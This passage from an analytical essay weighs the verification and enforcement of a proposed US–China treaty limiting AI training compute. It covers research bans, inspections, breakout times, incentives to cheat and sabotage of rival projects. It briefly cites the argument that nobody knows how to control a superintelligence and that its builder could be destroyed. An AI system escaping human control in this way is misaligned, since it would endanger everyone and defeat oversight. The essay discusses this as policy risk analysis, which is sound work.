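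The draft's strict limits would have prevented the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, this would be one of the most demanding arms-control agreements ever made. Their theory implies that it would also need some of the strongest enforcement.

A limit on computing power would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, two chips could do what 16 do now. A single advance can also bring a large drop, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. The draft would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification,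 with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview the relevant researchers, who Scher and colleagues estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

Limiting research is probably the weakest part of the design. A government can count chips, but ideas give it nothing physical to count. The Soviet biological weapons programme went on for about two decades with far more people and equipment than a small research group needs.

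An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Each would use its own people and intelligence to verify the other's compliance instead of relying on a neutral agency's verdict. This suits two rivals that would not trust the same agency, but they could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Coalition members would search for undeclared chips by combining supply-chain records, intelligence, whistleblower reports and challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

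If a state broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. Scher and colleagues aim these measures mainly at countries outside the agreement, where they are most plausible. The United States and China together could deny most countries the chips they need, but could not so easily deny them to each other. Disrupting a project inside a nuclear power could also start a war.

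The draft also leaves states the means to break out. A state that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in about 23 days. By contrast, loading extra warheads onto American submarines would take many months. Nobody knows whether 23 days of training would be enough to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen a breakout to a decade or more. They chose instead to rely on monitoring and a quick response, so that people could keep using existing AI.

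Russia has no special role in the draft, although the council could admit other powerful states. A training limit could begin without Russia, because most leading developers are American or Chinese, but it could not leave Russia out for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if nobody enforced the limit on other countries, the next-closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, by contrast, would not cover the largest arsenal until Russia joined.

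### Nothing to measure?

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that arms control is not ready for AI. Nuclear verification relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could repeat, such as those that distinguished banned from permitted missiles under the INF Treaty. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. Researchers are studying what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

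Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz add three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital and does not need the same huge infrastructure. It also changes so fast that a treaty could be out of date before negotiators finished it.

The objection about measurement is strongest against rules on what a model may do. It is weaker against a limit on training, because inspectors would count physical things, chips and operations, and would not have to judge whether a model was dangerous. The claim about infrastructure also fits the most capable models poorly, since training them takes thousands of expensive chips.

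This reply leaves the problem unsolved, because the capability that 10²⁴ operations can produce keeps growing, while a warhead's destructive power stays the same from year to year. Two governments could therefore comply fully and still end up with the systems they meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues concede that even perfect proof that a state kept a technical rule would not show that the rule had made anyone safer.

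Private companies create a different difficulty. An American president who promised to limit AI training would be promising mainly on behalf of firms, and would need a law to make them comply. But a secret American project would be harder to hide, because thousands of employees can change jobs and talk to journalists. China's government has more control over its companies, which would help it both carry out a promise and conceal a violation.

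Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time for limits may not have come, and favour confidence-building measures instead. The incident channel would be one such measure. Their view seems right for military uses of AI, where there is little to count. But waiting will make training harder to limit, because more chips will exist and each will be harder to trace.

### If the winner takes everything

Many people doubt that any inspection system could restrain a government that expected the first superintelligence to give its owner lasting dominance. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a large enough gain would outweigh even certain detection. American and Chinese officials talk as if falling behind were the main danger. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and Baker and colleagues quote a Chinese warning that failing to develop "is the greatest threat to security".

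Scher and colleagues reply that winning the race may be worthless, because nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and the country that builds one could be destroyed along with everyone else. Whether this risk removes the temptation to cheat depends on what leaders believe. In the earlier example, mutual restraint was worth 3 and a decisive victory 20. If a leader thinks a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, they would prefer restraint only if catastrophe is more than 7.5 times as bad as victory is good. At a 1 per cent chance, it would have to be more than 84 times as bad.

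A shared fear could thus make the promise credible without much punishment, but only if each government felt it and knew that the other did too. Otherwise, the less worried one would be more tempted to cheat, and its rival would have reason to expect this. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop. The signs since then are mixed. Xi called for safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But Xi gave up nothing by saying this, and China, which is slightly behind, would also benefit from slowing the United States.

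A second reply is that even a decisive advantage takes time to build. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the other side can react before a new weapon is ready. If monitors had a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project, they would find a 12-month project before it finished 93 per cent of the time, but a three-month project only 49 per cent of the time. Verification is therefore less useful when development is faster, and AI systems that speed up AI research would weaken it. AI already writes much of the code at leading companies. Scher and colleagues say that if a model could do most of the research itself, an agreement would need more intrusive checks, because it would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

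The other side must also be able to stop a violation it discovers. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Unlike sanctions, sabotage could take effect before the cheater had won. But it would make a false alarm far more dangerous, and the cargo ship episode showed that a state can send up aircraft because of a confident but mistaken report.

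Neither country has an obvious reason to accept a freeze on the terms available now. The United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. China would be freezing the competition while Washington still restricts which chips it can buy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting left that dispute open. The restrictions also encourage China to build its own chip industry. Bessent thinks this industry is many years behind, but as it grows, inspectors would have a second supply chain to monitor, and China would have to open its factories to them.

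Scher and colleagues propose starting with openness and confidence-building, then adding limits as political support grows. The dialogue and the incident channel could serve as a first stage, and earlier arms control often developed in stages. But the stages might take too long. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, after four years a run of about 10²² operations, the level below which the draft requires no monitoring, would produce roughly what a run at the draft's upper limit produces today.
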